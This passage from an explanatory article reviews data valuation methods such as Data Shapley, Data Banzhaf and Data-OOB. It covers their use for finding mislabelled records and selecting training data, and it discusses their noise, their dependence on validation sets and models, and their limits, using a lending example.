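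Datamodel scores depend on whether the subsets contain 10%, 50% or 75% of the data, much as LIME's explanations depend on its kernel width. Ilyas and colleagues found that the most useful fraction varied with the task. The formulas may also fit less well in other applications. *Datamodel-Based Data Selection for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2025) used a linear formula to choose data for controlling a vehicle, and predicted and actual costs had an average rank correlation of 0.71. The formula still chose a subset in the best 15% in eight of ten situations.

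Training 300,000 large language models is infeasible. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) claims in its subtitle that "Data Influences Models Consistently Across Scale". If this is true, researchers could study how the data affects small models and apply the results to large ones.

### Finding wrong labels and harmful records

Ghorbani and Zou deliberately mislabeled 600 of 3,000 emails, 100 of 1,000 pictures of flowers and 100 of 1,000 pictures of clothes, then inspected the examples in each dataset from the lowest score upwards. In all three datasets, using Data Shapley scores uncovered the wrong labels after fewer inspections than using leave-one-out scores, which did little better than a random search on the emails and the clothes.

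Wang and Jia (2022) report less encouraging figures in *Data Banzhaf*. They tested Data Shapley and several alternatives on 13 datasets, using neural networks whose training involves random choices. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that are flagged. When a method flags as many examples as there are wrong labels, the two shares are equal and F1 is that share. Data Shapley's F1 ranged from 0.12 to 0.65. On the four largest datasets, no method scored above 0.22, so most of the flagged examples were probably labelled correctly.

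Some experiments tested whether removing low-scoring data improved the model. Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 pictures of seven kinds of skin lesion with an image search engine and scored each by how much it helped a network classify 400 pictures taken by specialists. When they deleted the pictures with negative scores and gave more weight to the highest-scoring ones, accuracy on another 400 specialist pictures rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. Guessing would be right 14% of the time, so the improvement is worthwhile, but the model is still far from a usable diagnostic tool. A team that already had 400 labelled specialist pictures should also try training on them directly.

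On a larger scale, Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about ten billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the Pile, a public collection of text that its creators had already filtered. About 16% of the texts had negative scores. A new network trained without them needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test error. Choosing which texts to remove with *influence functions*, an older approximation to leave-one-out, worked slightly less well. Some of the removed texts were visibly poor, but others may only have been unlike the validation texts. The scores also came from a complete first training run, so a team that trained only once more would use more computation than it saved.

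Data Shapley can also score groups of records, which would suit a lender that suspects one of its branches keeps bad records. Ghorbani and Zou treated 22 British health centres as the players, using UK Biobank records to predict colon cancer. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative score. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer overall, but in Nottingham the patients with and without the disease did not differ significantly in age (p = 0.14). This is a good reason to check Nottingham's records, but it doesn't prove they are bad. The training data included only 3,180 patients, or about 145 per centre, so a test on one centre could easily miss a real difference in age.

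### Noise from retraining

Adding one record to thousands usually changes accuracy very little, and retraining a neural network with a different random seed can change it more. Wang and Jia calculated data values for CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the randomness in training, and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Data Shapley, which means the rankings had almost nothing in common.

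Part of the trouble comes from how Shapley's formula weights subsets of the data. It gives every subset size the same total weight, so the few subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the data each count heavily. Random variation in training a handful of models can therefore change the ranking.

Wang and Jia's solution is the *Banzhaf value*, an older measure of voting power that gives every subset the same weight. They prove that, among a broad class of similar scores including Data Shapley and leave-one-out, it withstands the most noise before two clearly different examples swap places. In their CIFAR-10 test, the correlation between runs rose to 0.856. The Banzhaf value also takes less computation to estimate, because every model is used to score every record. The analyst trains models on random subsets and scores each record by subtracting the average accuracy of the models trained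 without it from that of the models trained with it.

The Banzhaf values for the three records are 0.20, 0.20 and −0.15, the same as the coefficients in the linear formula. They add up to 0.25 instead of 0.3. The difference would matter to a company dividing a payment among people who supplied data, but not to an engineer who only needs a ranking.

Data Banzhaf's greater stability made it only modestly better at finding wrong labels. It had a higher F1 than Data Shapley on eight of the 13 datasets, a lower F1 on four and the same on one. Nearly all subsets of 1,000 records contain between 450 and 550 of them, so the Banzhaf value measures what a record adds to roughly half of the data. A record that is useful only when data are very scarce, or only when they are plentiful, may get a misleading score.

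### Valuable for what?

A data value depends on the validation set as much as on the record. Ghorbani and Zou scored face photographs for a network that classifies people as men or women. Only 21% of the training photographs showed women, while the validation photographs were balanced by sex and skin colour. Every photograph with a negative score showed a man. Those photographs could have scored negative without being faulty, because the training data had too many like them for this purpose. Removing them and giving more weight to the most valuable ones raised accuracy from 84.1% to 91.5%.

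The same dependence can hide faults, such as incomes that the lender updated after borrowers had lost their jobs. If the validation records come from the same files, those incomes will predict repayment well and the faulty records will get high scores. Data valuation is therefore most useful to a lender that has a small set of carefully checked validation records.

Records that help a small group can also get low scores. If few validation borrowers are self-employed, records that improve predictions for them will add little to overall accuracy. In hospital data that Ghorbani and Zou divided into demographic groups, racial minorities tended to have lower scores. They do not report why. An engineer who deleted low-scoring records without looking at them could make a model worse for the people it already served badly.

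The scores also change with the type of model. Ghorbani and Zou ranked the 22 health centres for ten cancer prediction tasks using three types of model. The average rank correlation was 0.52 between logistic regression and random forests, 0.42 between random forests and nearest neighbours, and 0.32 between logistic regression and nearest neighbours. They say that a record with little value in one context may be very valuable in another.

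*Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) describes a variant that addresses part of this problem by averaging a record's score over many datasets the lender might have collected. The score then depends less on which other records happen to be in the files. The lender must still choose a model and a measure of performance.

More recent work treats these choices as a serious weakness. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue that small, reasonable changes to the utility function can substantially shift both Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf scores, and that people can exploit this with little effort to move value from some records to others. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) addresses a related problem, described in its subtitle as "How Validation Structure Distorts Data Valuation". An engineer looking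 for faults can tolerate some arbitrariness because someone will check the flagged records. It is much harder to accept if the scores determine how much people are paid for their data.

### Choosing which data to keep

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, prove that without further assumptions about the utility function, training on the records with the highest Data Shapley scores can be no better than choosing records at random. Their proof adapts Bilodeau and colleagues' argument about feature scores. For any set of Data Shapley scores and any two different sets of records, there are two utility functions that both produce those scores, one favouring the first set and the other the second. The scores alone therefore cannot show which set is better. The result also covers leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value.

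One of their examples, adapted here to bank branches, shows how duplicates cause the problem. Suppose a lender's borrowers are employed, self-employed or retired in equal numbers, and a model predicts correctly only for the kinds of borrower in its training data. The lender can afford the records of only two of its three branches.

| Branches used | Each branch has a different kind of borrower | Branches 1 and 2 have the same employed and self-employed borrowers, and branch 3 has the retired ones |
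|---|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |
| Data Shapley score of each branch | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Any two branches are equally good in the first situation, but in the second, choosing branches 1 and 2 wastes half the budget on copies. The scores are identical in both situations because branches 1 and 2 split the credit for the records they have in common. Splitting the credit is fair if the lender wants to pay the branches, but it hides that one of these two is redundant.

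Wang and colleagues also consider data that mix good and bad records, where replacing a bad record with a good one never makes the model worse. They prove that if the lender wants to keep as many records as there are good ones, those with the highest Data Shapley scores are the best possible choice. This fits the three-record example, where a and b have the top two scores.

Their experiments agree with both results. They compared the records that Data Shapley selected with 50,000 random selections of the same size. On clean data, Data Shapley did about as well as the average random selection, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse, and much worse than the best one. After the researchers flipped many of the labels, it matched or beat the best random selection. They measured performance on the same validation data used to calculate the scores, which probably favors Data Shapley and makes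 its poor results on clean data more convincing.

Wang and colleagues suggest a way to predict whether Data Shapley will select good training data. The analyst fits a simple formula that gives each record a fixed weight and assumes a model's performance rises with the total weight of the records it was trained on. If the formula accurately predicts the performance of models trained on various subsets, Data Shapley usually selects good data. The check can reuse models the analyst trained to estimate the scores, but Wang and colleagues are less confident about using it to compare datasets from different fields.

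### Simpler label checks

An engineer who only wants to find wrong labels may not need game theory; a simple alternative is to compare each record's label with those of similar records. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) identifies disagreement with neighbours as the strongest sign of a wrong label. The nearest-neighbour version of Data Shapley uses much the same evidence. In the example, the borrower scored −2/3 because their label differed from that of a similar validation case.

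Another check, *Data-OOB*, trains a few dozen models on random samples of the data. For each record, it then looks at the probability that the models not trained on that record assign to its label. If most of them predict that a borrower repaid but the file shows a default, someone should check the file. This takes perhaps 50 training runs, compared with the 40,000 that Wang, Yang and colleagues used to estimate Data Shapley scores. Data-OOB also flags correct but unusual records, such as a wealthy borrower who really did default.

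Finding wrong labels and finding the most damaging records are different tasks. The 2026 study of nearest neighbours compared two ways of measuring a classifier's performance. A soft measure counts how many of a case's neighbours have the right label, while a hard measure counts only whether the final answer is right. Soft scores found many mislabelled examples, but correcting them did little for accuracy. Hard scores found fewer random errors but more of the examples that changed the classifier's answers, and removing those improved accuracy significantly. If expert checking is expensive, the hard measure may be the better guide. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, also found that a soft measure was better at finding wrong labels than the original nearest-neighbour method on most datasets.

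Both kinds of method can fail completely when the labels have an unusual meaning. *CAVA* (2026) tests them on *complementary labels*, which name a class the picture does not belong to, such as "not a dog". A faulty complementary label names the true class, such as "not a cat" on a picture of a cat. Nearest-neighbour Data Shapley treats this as the ordinary label "cat", which looks correct. Its AUC for distinguishing valid labels from faulty ones was between 0 and 0.005 in all eight tests, so it ranked almost every faulty label above almost every valid one. Data-OOB's AUC ranged from 0 to 1, depending on the dataset and the proportion of faulty labels.

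An engineer who noticed the reversal could read the ranking backwards, but the scores alone would not reveal it. It is therefore worth checking a few dozen records from both ends of the ranking by hand before deleting any.
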